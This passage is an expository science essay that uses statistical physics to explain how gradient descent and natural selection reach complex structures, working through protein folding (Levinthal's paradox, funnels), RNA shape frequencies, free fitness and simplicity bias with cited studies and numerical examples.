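# How simple optimisation and selection reach complex structure, and what statistical physics explains about it

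## The puzzle, and the physics needed to state it

Local dynamics are rules that change a system in small steps, using only information about its present state and the states close to it. One example is gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters). Another is natural selection, which acts on organisms that vary, pass on their variations and leave unequal numbers of offspring. Together these rules have produced enzymes, eyes and software that recognises faces, although neither rule contains a description of any of them.

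A system of N parts, each with m possible states, has m^N configurations, and this number becomes too large for any conceivable search to cover long before N reaches the size of a real protein, genome or network. Blind search, which draws configurations at random and checks them, is therefore hopeless. A local rule also visits only a tiny fraction of these configurations and has no information about the rest, yet it often reaches a remarkable one. Statistical physicists, who derive the behaviour of large systems from the number and energies of their configurations, took up a version of this problem after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal posed it for proteins in the 1960s.

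Complex structure here means an arrangement of many parts with a property that depends on the parts jointly and that a random arrangement would almost never have. Examples are a chain that holds one particular fold, a program that copies itself, and a set of parameters that sorts unfamiliar images correctly. The structure need not be useful, so a salt crystal also qualifies. One can estimate how rare such arrangements are.

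### Two local rules

A landscape assigns a number to every possible configuration of a system. For a molecule the number is its energy, for a neural network it is the loss (a measure of the network's error), and for an organism it is fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. Lower values are better for energy and loss, but higher values are better for fitness.

Gradient descent uses the local slope of the landscape directly. If x stands for all the parameters and E(x) for the loss, the rule is

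dx/dt = −α ∇E(x),

where the gradient ∇E(x) lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and α, the learning rate, sets the pace. Training software calculates this list from the error and moves every parameter at once in the direction of steepest descent. The calculation is exact at the present point and contains nothing about what lies further off.

Selection involves no such calculation. Copying errors change organisms at random, and most are harmful or have no effect. Change gains a direction only afterwards, when some variants leave more copies than others. This is wasteful, since many variants die out for each one that spreads, but it works even where nobody could write down a gradient.

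The two rules are nonetheless closer than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, took a very simple evolutionary scheme and worked out its average effect. Add to every parameter of a network an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². If the loss falls, keep the change. If it rises by ΔE, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔE), where a larger β makes a stricter rule, and otherwise go back to the old network. Then repeat. The proposed changes point uphill and downhill equally often, but the rule discards some of the uphill ones, and the steepest most often, so the survivors lean downhill. For small σ the average movement per step comes to

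−(βσ²/2) ∇E(x),

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The factor of one half is there because the rule thins out only the uphill half of the proposals. When β is infinite, so that no uphill change survives, the average direction stays the same but the length of the step no longer depends on the steepness. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the correspondence for mutations of finite size as well.

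The result concerns averages over many runs. In a single run with small mutations, the random jitter in each parameter is large compared with the drift. The result also covers only a single mutating network, not a population, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, in which networks exchange information or change their wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Real organisms recombine their genes and alter one another's fitness. So the result supports applying the same landscape arguments to both processes when steps are small, but it gives little reason to call evolution a kind of gradient descent.

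### Levinthal's estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only after folding into a particular three-dimensional shape, called the native state. If chemists unfold a protein and then return it to slightly salty water, it can refold unaided. In *How to Fold Graciously*, the notes of a talk, Levinthal (1969) estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, which he estimated is enough time to pass through at most 10⁸ of them.

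Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give a more modest version that has become standard. They assume a chain with 100 bonds between neighbouring amino acids, each with three possible states, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, configurations. At 10¹³ configurations a second, a very generous rate, trying them all would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Other authors assume two states per unit and a picosecond for each trial, which reduces the time to some 10¹⁰ years, still far too long for a cell. Measured folding times range from microseconds to hours, according to the review *Life in Phases*.

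Levinthal himself thought that small stretches of the chain quickly form stable contacts, which then guide how the rest folds. He inferred that the final shape only has to sit in an energy well deep enough to survive disturbance, even if another shape has lower energy. His evidence included a mutant bacterial enzyme that would refold only below 37 °C but, once formed, stayed intact up to 90 °C. The slow step was the pairing of two already folded chains, so the experiment bears more on assembly than on folding, but it does show that a structure can survive in conditions where it could not form.

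The weak point of the paradox is its assumption that the landscape is flat. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues explain in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* that the estimate treats every configuration on the way as equally likely, as if the landscape were a golf course with a single hole. We need a few ideas from physics to see how much it matters if the landscape isn't flat.

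### Energy against number

Water molecules jostle a protein constantly, and the natural unit for the energies involved is kT, the temperature T multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k. It is roughly the energy of one thermal jolt. In a system left to settle at a fixed temperature, the probability of a configuration with energy E is proportional to

e^(−E/kT).

This is the Boltzmann distribution. A configuration 2kT higher in energy than another is about 0.14 times as probable, and one 20kT higher is about two billionths as probable.

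Probability also depends on how many configurations there are of each kind. The entropy of a structure is the logarithm of the number Ω of configurations that realise it, S = k ln Ω. If all of them have energy E, their combined weight is Ω e^(−E/kT), and one can write this as e^(−F/kT) by defining

F = E − TS.

F is the free energy, and a system at equilibrium most often shows the structure with the lowest free energy. A folded protein has a lower energy than an unfolded one, but it has essentially one backbone shape, while the unfolded protein has an enormous number. Temperature sets how much the number of shapes counts relative to energy. Heating a protein makes the number of shapes count for more, so the protein unfolds, as happens in the white of a boiled egg.

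Water turns to ice by the same competition. Ice has lower energy, but liquid water has more possible arrangements, and below 0 °C the lower energy outweighs the larger number of arrangements. A phase transition is an abrupt change of this kind in a system's overall behaviour as some quantity, here temperature, varies smoothly. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as the regularity of a crystal's spacing. The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of a very large system. *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding* (Bryngelson and Wolynes, 1987) describes folding as a transition of this type, made less sharp by the protein's finite size. Under ordinary conditions, smaller proteins are either folded or unfolded, and hardly ever in between.

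All of this presumes equilibrium, and equilibrium has a stricter meaning than constancy. At equilibrium every step occurs as often backwards as forwards, or in symbols

P(a) W(a→b) = P(b) W(b→a),

where P is the probability of a configuration and W the rate of a step between two of them. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, spell out why: a standing one-way flow at equilibrium could drive a perpetual motion machine. A bath with the tap running and the plug out can also hold a constant level, but only while water passes through it. Physicists call a condition of that sort, in which the statistics stay constant because energy keeps flowing through the system, a non-equilibrium steady state. A candle flame is one, and a living cell resembles one over short times. The Boltzmann formula does not in general apply to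 them.

With finite β and unlimited time, the training scheme that Whitelam and colleagues analysed would settle into a Boltzmann distribution, with the loss as energy and 1/β as temperature. A real training run may stop long before that, in which case an equilibrium argument about it needs separate support.

### What a small bias does

Zwanzig and colleagues kept Levinthal's chain and changed one thing. Each of the N bonds is either correct or incorrect, with ν ways of being incorrect, and each incorrect bond costs an extra energy U. Bonds flip independently. Write w for the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong and c for the rate at which a wrong one comes right. The Boltzmann distribution fixes the ratio of the two:

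K = w/c = ν e^(−U/kT).

For long chains, the average time until all the bonds are correct for the first time is then approximately

t ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N w).

The formula follows from a simple argument. Each bond is correct a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so all N are correct a fraction 1/(1 + K)^N of the time. Once all are correct, each can become incorrect at rate w, so the chain stays fully correct for 1/(N w) on average. Dividing this duration by the fraction of time the chain is fully correct gives the typical wait between such periods. The chain usually moves far from the correct state in between, so the wait for the first such period is about the same.

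Zwanzig and colleagues set N = 100, ν = 2 and c = 10⁹ per second. Those values give the following times.

| Penalty U per wrong bond | K | Bonds correct at equilibrium | Average time to first perfect chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 kT | 0.74 | 58% | about 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 0.27 | 79% | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | 0.10 | 91% | about 1.5 microseconds |

The time in the first row exceeds Levinthal's 10²⁷ years only because this chain changes configuration fewer than 10¹³ times a second. At a penalty of 2kT, K = 2e⁻² = 0.27, and 1.27¹⁰⁰ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Dividing this by N w, which is 2.7 × 10¹⁰ per second, gives 0.94 seconds. A penalty of 2kT per bond, well within the range of ordinary molecular forces, thus shortens the search time by some 36 orders of magnitude. The flip rate c is a guess, as Zwanzig and colleagues concede, but an error of a few powers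 of ten in it changes the required penalty only slightly.

People sometimes read too much into this calculation. One second is the time the chain takes to first reach the fully correct state. At 2kT it stays there for about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, then returns to its usual condition, with some 21 bonds wrong. For the chain to be perfect half the time, the same formulas require a penalty of about 5.7kT. The search time also still grows exponentially with the number of bonds. The bias reduces the base from 3 to 1.27, which is enough for 100 bonds, but a chain of 200 with the same bias would need more than 300 years. And because the bonds are independent, the share of correct ones changes gradually with temperature, so the model has no folding transition. Zwanzig's later model, in *Simple model of protein folding kinetics* (1995), does have one, with an energy gap between the native state and competing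 states and a free-energy barrier to folding.

A further limitation, which matters more for the general puzzle, is that the modellers built the right answer for each bond into the protein model. Zwanzig and colleagues compare their chain with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which random typing has to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 27 characters and 28 places there are about 10⁴⁰ possibilities. If every correct letter stays fixed once typed, the line appears after about 105 rounds of 28 keystrokes. The search is this fast because each letter is marked separately, and marking requires knowing the line. The penalty U plays the same role in the protein model, because it penalises each incorrect bond regardless of the state of the other 99.

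### Funnels, and chains that get stuck

In a real protein the units interact, and a favourable contact between one pair can force an unfavourable contact elsewhere, as when bringing two oily units together pushes another oily unit against a watery one. Physicists call such conflict frustration. The term comes from the study of spin glasses, which are magnets in which the forces between atoms conflict at random. Bryngelson and Wolynes applied the mathematics of spin glasses to protein folding. They treated the energies of wrong contacts as random numbers and assumed that correct contacts are, on average, lower in energy and consistent with one another, which they called the principle of minimal frustration. Their model chain has the expected unfolded and folded phases, and also a frozen phase, in which each molecule gets stuck in a low-energy shape that is usually wrong and differs from molecule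 to molecule.

Bryngelson and colleagues turned this into the picture of a funnel. Let n measure how closely a configuration resembles the native state, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identity. Three quantities depend on n: the average energy Ē(n), which falls as n rises; the spread ΔE(n) of energies around that average, which measures roughness; and the entropy S₀(n), which also falls, since fewer shapes resemble the native one closely. The free energy is

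F(n) = Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/(2kT) − T S₀(n).

The first term pulls the chain towards the native state and the last pulls it away. The middle term is the contribution of low-energy wrong shapes, which can trap the chain. As the temperature falls, the chain occupies fewer of the shapes open to it, until at ΔE = kT √(2S₀/k) it freezes into one. For a compact chain of 100 units with about 1.5 shapes per unit, a figure that Bryngelson and colleagues give as typical, this threshold is a spread of only 9kT over the whole molecule. Folding succeeds when the overall slope towards the native state is steep enough for the chain to reach it above the freezing temperature.

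Two model chains of 27 units on a cubic grid show the contrast. Both are made from two types of unit, and units of the same type attract strongly when they touch. In the first chain's lowest-energy shape, all 28 contacts are strong. Most shapes with slightly higher energy share 18 to 26 of those contacts, so they are close to it in structure as well as in energy. The second chain's lowest-energy shape has four weak contacts, and some shapes with slightly higher energy share only 4 to 12 of its contacts. A chain stuck in one of those shapes has to unfold almost completely before it can fold again. In simulations, only the first chain folds well.

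By the late 1990s, researchers had come to think of folding usually as a biased search rather than a random one. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, observed that the bias also removed the need to postulate one special pathway, since many routes lead down a funnel.

Not everyone accepts that the funnel settles the matter. Ivankov and Finkelstein point to proteins at the midpoint of the transition, where the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. Free energy has no overall slope there, yet the proteins still fold, and they do so by crossing a barrier. On the golf course that barrier would be proportional to the length of the chain, because the chain would have to give up all its entropy before it gained any energy. Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that a folded core forms first and then grows unit by unit. Each unit that joins loses entropy and gains energy almost at once, and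 the shortfall arises only at the surface between the folded and unfolded parts. For a chain of L units the surface scales as L^(2/3), which gives a folding time of

t ≈ t₀ exp[(1 ± 0.5) L^(2/3)],

with t₀ around 10 nanoseconds. For 100 units that means anything from half a millisecond to about twelve days, with a central value of some 20 seconds, and in conditions where the folded state is the more stable one the times are shorter. Measured times fall within the predicted range, though the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed times is only about 0.69. This seems less a refutation of the funnel than a correction to its shape: an energy that falls on average is necessary, and the order in which a chain trades entropy for energy decides how long it takes.

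### Where a slope comes from

A random chain generally has a rough landscape. Bryngelson and colleagues cite experiments in which random and designed sequences usually folded into several structures rather than one. They also cite a proof that finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary sequence belongs to a class of problems (NP-complete) for which nobody knows a fast general method. That proof concerns the worst cases, and natural proteins need not be among them. Bryngelson and colleagues attribute the difference between natural proteins and random chains to evolution, which kept sequences that fold. Levinthal had also answered "Probably not" when asked whether any random sequence of 150 amino acids would need a unique fold.

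It is less certain how rare the good sequences are. *Modern and prebiotic amino acids support distinct structural profiles in proteins* reports experiments on libraries of up to 10¹² random sequences. Sequences made from today's amino acids tended to form local elements such as helices about as much as natural proteins do, but their solubility was limited. This suggests that local order arises easily in random sequences, while a whole stable fold is harder to obtain. In *The Emergence of Novel Versus Known Three-Dimensional Structures from Random Sequences*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used prediction software to compare two kinds of chain, each 120 units long. Chains made by repeating a random stretch in tandem were predicted to fold much more often than fully random ones, and experiments confirmed some of the novel structures.

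Selection may find such sequences quickly. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* (Sahakyan, Babajanyan and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of 100 short chains that began as random sequences, mostly without any fold. In each generation every chain mutated, a program predicted the resulting shapes, and chains with better scores were more likely to survive. Compact folds appeared across 200 runs, and 163 of the final structures held together in a separate physical simulation of their atoms. Accidental duplications of a whole sequence seldom lasted, but those that did often led to a large gain in complexity. Because the score rewarded predicted stability from the outset, the simulation shows that selection for folding can produce folding, but not whether early organisms were under such selection. All the evidence is computational.

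The slope that guides a folding chain is thus the product of another search, this time through sequences, and that search is local too, since mutations alter a sequence a little at a time. Moving the question from the molecule to its evolution does not answer it. Five explanations are available for why a local rule might reach a complex structure, at either level:

- A slope. Small changes towards the structure tend to be improvements in themselves, as in the funnel, so the rule needs no information about the end point.
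- Sheer volume. So many configurations realise the structure that a local rule is likely to run into it, even when better but scarcer alternatives exist.
- Stepping stones. Intermediate configurations are favoured for reasons of their own, and each brings a more complex one within reach.
- Connected regions of solutions. Solutions may be rare overall and still join up into regions that a system can enter, and then cross by small steps without ceasing to be a solution.
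- Persistence. However a structure first arose, it accumulates because it lasts, or copies itself, while other configurations break up.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same system, but they lead to different predictions. If volume is the reason, random sampling should find the same structures as the local rule. If stepping stones are the reason, removing the reward for the intermediates should stop the process. Each case therefore has to state the local rule, how rare the structure is among all configurations, what makes it reachable from where the rule starts, and which prediction of the physics has been tested. The test is the easiest part to skip, because anyone can draw a funnel-shaped energy landscape that leads to a known outcome. The range of folding times that Ivankov and Finkelstein derived was testable, because the measured times could have fallen outside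 it.

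## RNA molecules: when common shapes beat fitter ones

Short RNA molecules are a good test of the explanation by sheer volume, because a computer can fold every possible sequence and count how many give each shape. Researchers can then check whether evolution reaches the fittest shapes or the ones that the most sequences produce.

An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, the bases G, C, A and U. The chain folds back on itself where stretches of it can pair. G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The list of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, which this section calls its "shape", and biologists write it with dots and brackets. In `...((....))....` the fourth base pairs with the eleventh and the fifth with the tenth, and the other eleven are unpaired. Stacked pairs lower the free energy and loops raise it, so standard software searches for the set of pairs with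 the lowest total free energy. This is quick and fairly accurate, but predicting the full three-dimensional form is hard.

The rule that determines an RNA molecule's shape from its sequence is a genotype-phenotype map. The genotype is the inherited sequence, and the phenotype is the resulting structure or behaviour, on which selection acts. There are 4^L sequences of L bases but only about 1.8^L shapes, so many sequences must share a shape. An unpaired base can often change without disturbing the fold. A paired base can also change if the new base still pairs with its partner, which is possible because six of the sixteen combinations of two bases can pair. Mutations that leave the shape unchanged are called neutral. They connect many of the sequences for one shape into large regions, through which a population can drift without changing shape.

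Some shapes have far more sequences than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, folded all 4²⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) sequences of 20 bases into 11,219 shapes. For the third most common shape, the largest connected region alone contains about 460 million sequences, so a random sequence has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of landing in it. Most shapes are far rarer. Even among molecules of 12 bases, the number of sequences per shape varies by about five orders of magnitude. One reason is that each base that is free to vary multiplies the number of sequences by up to four, so ten more free bases can give a shape a million times as many.

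### Log fitness as an energy

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, used an exact analogy with thermodynamics to work out how much such numbers should matter when another shape is fitter. Their result covered a family of simple evolutionary models. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, later showed that it holds much more widely.

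If mutations are rare in an asexual population of N individuals, each new mutant line either dies out or takes over the whole population ("fixes") before the next one appears. Nearly all the time, every individual has the same genotype, so we can treat the population as a single point that jumps from genotype to genotype. For a gene of L bases, this requires a mutation rate per base below roughly 1/(L N ln N). With 20 bases and 700 individuals, the limit is about one mutation per 90,000 copyings of a base.

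The rate of jumps from genotype a to genotype b is the number of b mutants that arise per generation, multiplied by the chance that any one of them fixes:

W(a→b) = N μ φ(r), with r = f(b)/f(a).

Here μ is the mutation rate from a to b, f is fitness and φ is the chance of fixing. The value of φ depends on how individuals reproduce. In the Moran model, one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another chosen at random. The chance is then

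φ(r) = (1 − r⁻¹) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ).

For a mutant that is 1% fitter in a population of 700, this comes to about one in 100. Most beneficial mutants therefore die out by bad luck while they are still few. The opposite jump, in which the worse genotype replaces the better one, succeeds about once in 106,000 attempts. Dividing the first chance by the second gives roughly 1,050, and in general

φ(r) / φ(1/r) = r^(N−1).

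The last step uses the equilibrium condition from the previous section, P(a) W(a→b) = P(b) W(b→a). If mutation is equally frequent in both directions, N and μ cancel, which leaves P(b)/P(a) = (f(b)/f(a))^(N−1). The long-run probability of a genotype g is therefore proportional to

f(g)^(N−1) = e^((N−1) ln f(g)).

This has the form of the Boltzmann distribution e^(−E/kT), with negative log fitness in place of energy and N − 1 in place of 1/kT. A smaller population corresponds to a higher temperature, because chance more strongly affects which individuals leave offspring.

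Manhart and colleagues found that a power of fitness is the only possible form for any model with this kind of balance. Going from a to c by way of b must change the probability by the same factor as going directly. The ratio of the two fixing chances, ψ, must therefore satisfy ψ(r₁)ψ(r₂) = ψ(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the fitness ratios for the two steps, and only powers of r do. The exponent depends on the model. It is about 2(N − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model, where each generation replaces the last all at once and each offspring's parent is drawn in proportion to fitness. Balance is not exact in that model, but the logarithm of ψ stays within 5% of the formula for fitness ratios from about 0.1 to 10. If N oscillates quickly, its harmonic mean replaces it in the exponent, so a population that swings between 80 and 120 behaves like a constant population of 98.

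### A million sequences against 1% of fitness

Selection acts on the shape, so the probabilities of all sequences with the same shape add up. Let Ω be their number, f their common fitness and ν the exponent. The shape then has a long-run probability proportional to

Ω f^ν = e^(νG), where G = ln f + (ln Ω)/ν.

G is the free fitness, which Iwasa introduced in 1988. It is free energy with the sign reversed, where ln Ω is the entropy and 1/ν is the temperature. In the long run, a population most often has the shape with the highest G. If mutation favours some bases over others, Ω becomes the share of time that the population would spend on the shape under mutation alone, instead of a plain count. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* applies this version, called mutational entropy, to protein stability.

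Suppose shape A has a million times as many sequences as shape B, but B is 1% fitter. In the Wright–Fisher model with a population of N, the odds of B against A are 10⁻⁶ × 1.01^(2(N−1)). The odds are even when 2(N − 1) ln 1.01 = ln 10⁶, so N − 1 = 13.8/0.0199 and N is about 695.

| Population size N | Factor from fitness | Long-run odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 140,000 to 1 for A |
| 500 | 21,000 | 49 to 1 for A |
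| 700 | 1.1 million | 1.1 to 1 for B |
| 1,000 | 430 million | 430 to 1 for B |

Near the balance point, every 50 additional individuals multiply the odds in favour of B by about 2.7. In the Moran model, which has a smaller exponent, the balance point is near 1,390 individuals. In both models, the common shape A wins in small populations because many more sequences fold into it, even though every mutant of shape B is fitter than A.

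In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, Vanchurin, Koonin and colleagues doubt that population size really is an inverse temperature. They point out that the probabilities depend on population size only through its product with another parameter, which reflects the environment. That parameter can be set to one while the environment stays fixed, but they prefer to keep the two quantities separate in general. Koonin had been less cautious in 2011, when he described the role of population size in *Are There Laws of Genome Evolution?* as clearly analogous to that of temperature. The distinction matters because population size fixes the temperature only when the scale of fitness differences is also fixed. In the example, if a change in the environment raised B's advantage from 1% to 2%, the balance would move from about 695 individuals to about 350, just as if the temperature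 had halved.

Vanchurin, Koonin and colleagues also compare the model to an ideal gas, whose molecules do not interact, because in their view it leaves out interactions between mutations. This claim seems too strong for the version Manhart and colleagues derived. Their formula holds for any assignment of fitness to whole sequences, so the effect of one mutation can depend on all the others in the gene. The formula does leave out competition between mutant lines that spread at the same time.

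### How many sequences lie near the top

In the example, all sequences with the same shape are equally fit. Often fitness varies by degrees instead, and the effect of entropy then depends on how many sequences are just below the maximum fitness. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, calculated this number for additive landscapes, in which each position in a sequence contributes to fitness independently of the others. Such a landscape has one peak, which can be reached from any sequence by single steps that each increase fitness.

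A normal curve describes the number of sequences at middling fitness well. Near the top it gives numbers that are too high by many orders of magnitude, and it even predicts sequences fitter than the fittest. Kinney found a different law there. Let ε be the shortfall from maximal fitness divided by the number of positions L. For long sequences whose positions have effects drawn from one well-behaved distribution, the density ρ of sequences at that shortfall follows

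ln ρ ≈ L B √ε,

where B depends on how common positions are at which the best letter barely beats the second best. The square root rises vertically from zero, so the number of sequences grows extremely fast just below the peak and more slowly further down. With L = 100 and, for illustration, B = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 per position gives a density of about 22,000, and a shortfall of 0.04 gives about 500 million.

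This determines how close to the peak a population should settle. Suppose that the contributions add up in log fitness. Lowering fitness by ε per position costs νε in the exponent of the long-run probability and gains B√ε from the larger number of sequences. The sum is highest at

ε = B² / (4ν²).

A finite population therefore spends most of its time somewhat below the peak, and doubling its size cuts the typical shortfall to a quarter.

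Kinney also fitted the law to two measured landscapes: a 75-base stretch of bacterial DNA that controls a gene's activity, and a protein domain of 55 amino acids. The best-fitting power of ε was about 0.40 rather than 0.5, as expected if many positions have little effect. On these and two simulated landscapes, the law fitted better than the normal curve over the top 26 to 34% of the range between average and maximal fitness. The law also holds when fitness is a curved function of an additive trait, provided the curve is still rising at the peak. It does not apply to RNA shapes, because the effect of changing a paired base depends on its partner, or to landscapes with many separate peaks.

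### Shapes that never arrive

The long-run formula describes a population that has had time to visit every shape, and to leave it again, many times over. Schaper and Louis calculated how long even the first visit takes. Let q be the probability that a random mutation, in a random sequence of the present shape, produces a particular new shape, and let μ now be the mutation rate per base. A population of N produces about NLμ mutations per generation, so the median waiting time is

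T = ln 2 / (N L μ q)

generations, as long as the population contains many different sequences. If nearly everyone has the same sequence, extra individuals only try the same neighbouring sequences again, and the population has to drift to other sequences before anything new turns up. In a large population of this kind, 3Lρ replaces N in the formula, where ρ is the fraction of mutations that are neutral. In both cases the waiting time is inversely proportional to q, and q is roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into the new shape.

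Sella and Hirsh's formula applies only when mutations are rare, and nearly all individuals are then alike. Under this condition, a larger population greatly improves B's long-run odds against A but hardly shortens the wait until B first appears.

To see how long these waits are, Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 100 molecules, each 20 bases long, with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per base. The population started in the large connected region of the third most common shape. Single mutations from that region lead to 8,638 other shapes. The most frequent of these appeared after about 1,000 generations, but 3,705 of them, or 43%, had still not appeared after two billion. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations. For an organism that divides every 20 minutes, 10¹³ generations take about 380 million years, although a more varied population would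 search faster. Another 2,580 shapes could not be reached from the region by a single mutation, even though some of them are common overall. The number of sequences that fold into a shape is therefore only a rough guide to how soon a population will find it.

In a second simulation, a population of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 12 bases long, started with a shape that 1,932 sequences fold into. Two other shapes were fitter. Mutations produced the first with probability 0.067 and the second with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often, and no single mutation led from one to the other. Schaper and Louis gave the first shape a fitness advantage of 0.2% and varied the second's advantage from 0.2% upwards. The first was much more likely to take over the population even when the second was much fitter, an effect they named the arrival of the frequent.

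Even a large advantage may not be enough for the rarer shape. A single beneficial mutant fixes with a probability of about twice its advantage, so by a rough calculation the rarer shape would need an advantage about 45 times larger, around 9%, to take over as often as the common one. Its prospects can be even worse because, while the population stays on one sequence, any shape next to that sequence turns up repeatedly, which gives the common shape several chances to fix in quick succession.

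The number of sequences per shape matters here in a different way than in free fitness, which compares how long a population stays on each shape once it can move freely between them. In the second simulation, the common shape won because it came first, and a population on its peak could not reach the fitter one in a single step. At high mutation rates the fitter shape turned up regularly, and Schaper and Louis suggest that free fitness could describe that regime. At these rates, molecules of the rarer shape also lost more of their offspring to harmful mutations, because fewer of their neighbouring sequences had the same shape. For longer molecules, whose waiting times differ by ten orders of magnitude or more, the assumption of equilibrium is much harder to defend.

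### Why common shapes tend to be simple

Counting sequences shows which shapes are common, but it would be more useful to predict what sort of shape will be common. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, base their answer on the old image of a monkey typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, the monkey types the 1,000-digit string 010101… with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, so the probability of producing the string rises to 1/M²¹. A string without any pattern doesn't become more likely, because no short program produces it.

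The length of the shortest program that produces an output is its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute it, so researchers substitute a measurable quantity K̃, such as the length of the output after compression. For a map from sequences to outputs, the probability that a random sequence gives the output p then obeys

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on p. The bound requires far more sequences than outputs, and a map whose rules stay simple as the system grows. RNA folding roughly meets both conditions, since the same few pairing rules apply to a molecule of any length. With a = 0.75 and b = 0, the values Johnston and colleagues use to illustrate the bound for protein complexes, ten more units of complexity lower the bound about 180-fold. Simplicity bias is the resulting tendency of random sequences to give outputs with short descriptions.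 The formula prevents complex shapes from being common, but some simple shapes may also be rare because it sets only an upper limit.

RNA databases let researchers test the volume explanation directly by comparing evolved shapes with randomly sampled ones. Johnston and colleagues took 40,554 natural RNA sequences of 30 bases with known or presumed functions. These fold into 17,603 of about three million possible shapes, and simple shapes are by far the most frequent. The shapes' frequencies in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with their frequencies among random sequences. Exact shapes hardly ever recur among molecules of 100 bases, so the researchers grouped these molecules only by how their paired stems are arranged. The 932 natural sequences fell into 16 or 17 groups (the researchers give both figures), and the correlation with random sampling rose to 0.92.

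*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports a similar comparison for molecules of 126 bases. About 10¹² such groups are possible, and the 68 found in a database of functional RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Martin and colleagues add that selection still matters. A random sequence with one of the common shapes would seldom do anything useful, and each functional molecule in the database became established through selection. The bias seems to determine which shapes are available to selection, which then picks out particular sequences.

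Proteins give a less direct test. Many proteins join into complexes of several units. Johnston and colleagues examined about 34,000 of these complexes, measuring complexity by the number of different kinds of contact surface each one needs. Complexes with few kinds, which are also the symmetrical ones, were much more frequent than a list of all possible arrangements would suggest. To test whether symmetry must improve fitness to become common, they simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together edge to edge. Fitness depended only on size and was highest for clusters of 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile clusters, only 17, or about one in a million, have at least the fourfold rotational symmetry of a square. Yet those 17 made up about 30% of the clusters that took over in the simulations. Since all 16-tile clusters were equally fit, the symmetrical ones were common because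 mutation produced them more often. The relation between frequency and complexity in the tiles also closely matched the protein data, although Johnston and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to chance.

Johnston and colleagues also looked for this pattern in something other than a shape, a model of the network of genes and proteins that times cell division in yeast. The model has 60 equations and 156 chemical parameters. They drew five million random sets of parameters and recorded when the concentration of one key pair of proteins rose and fell over a cycle. Simple curves were exponentially more common than complex ones, and the curve of real yeast was the simplest and most common. This is weaker evidence than the RNA comparison because it shows a bias in only one model and one natural outcome that agrees with it, and a yeast cell may also need a simple cycle. Johnston and colleagues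 cite similar findings for neural networks, which belong with the image classifiers below.

### Where selection overrides the bias

Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf responded that asymmetry may be useful in the nervous system and the architecture of the brain. In their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues see no reason to disagree, and add that complex and asymmetric structures occur at every scale of biology, from molecular machines to whole bodies. They also note that simple structures need not be symmetrical, since a short rule can generate the branching of a lung or a plant. They hold that variation produces simple structures most often, but that selection can favour others.

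The claim is stated so loosely that it could fit almost any finding, but in their reply Johnston and colleagues also make two predictions that could fail. The first is that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, which have had more time to find rare variants. The second is that random mutations should usually make a structure simpler. They cite studies of mammalian teeth and of leaves in support, but both predictions remain open for brains. In their original paper, they also note that the bias may be weak where a trait depends on very many genes and a population already contains plenty of variation, because mutation may then supply changes in all directions about equally.

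Martin and colleagues moved the question from molecules to whole body forms by studying biomorphs, the branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins invented to show the power of selection. Each biomorph has nine genes, all whole numbers. The first eight define a set of short lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. The study covered 46,118,408 genotypes, which produce about 9.8 million distinguishable drawings. About nine million of these drawings come from exactly two genotypes each, while the most common drawing comes from several orders of magnitude more.

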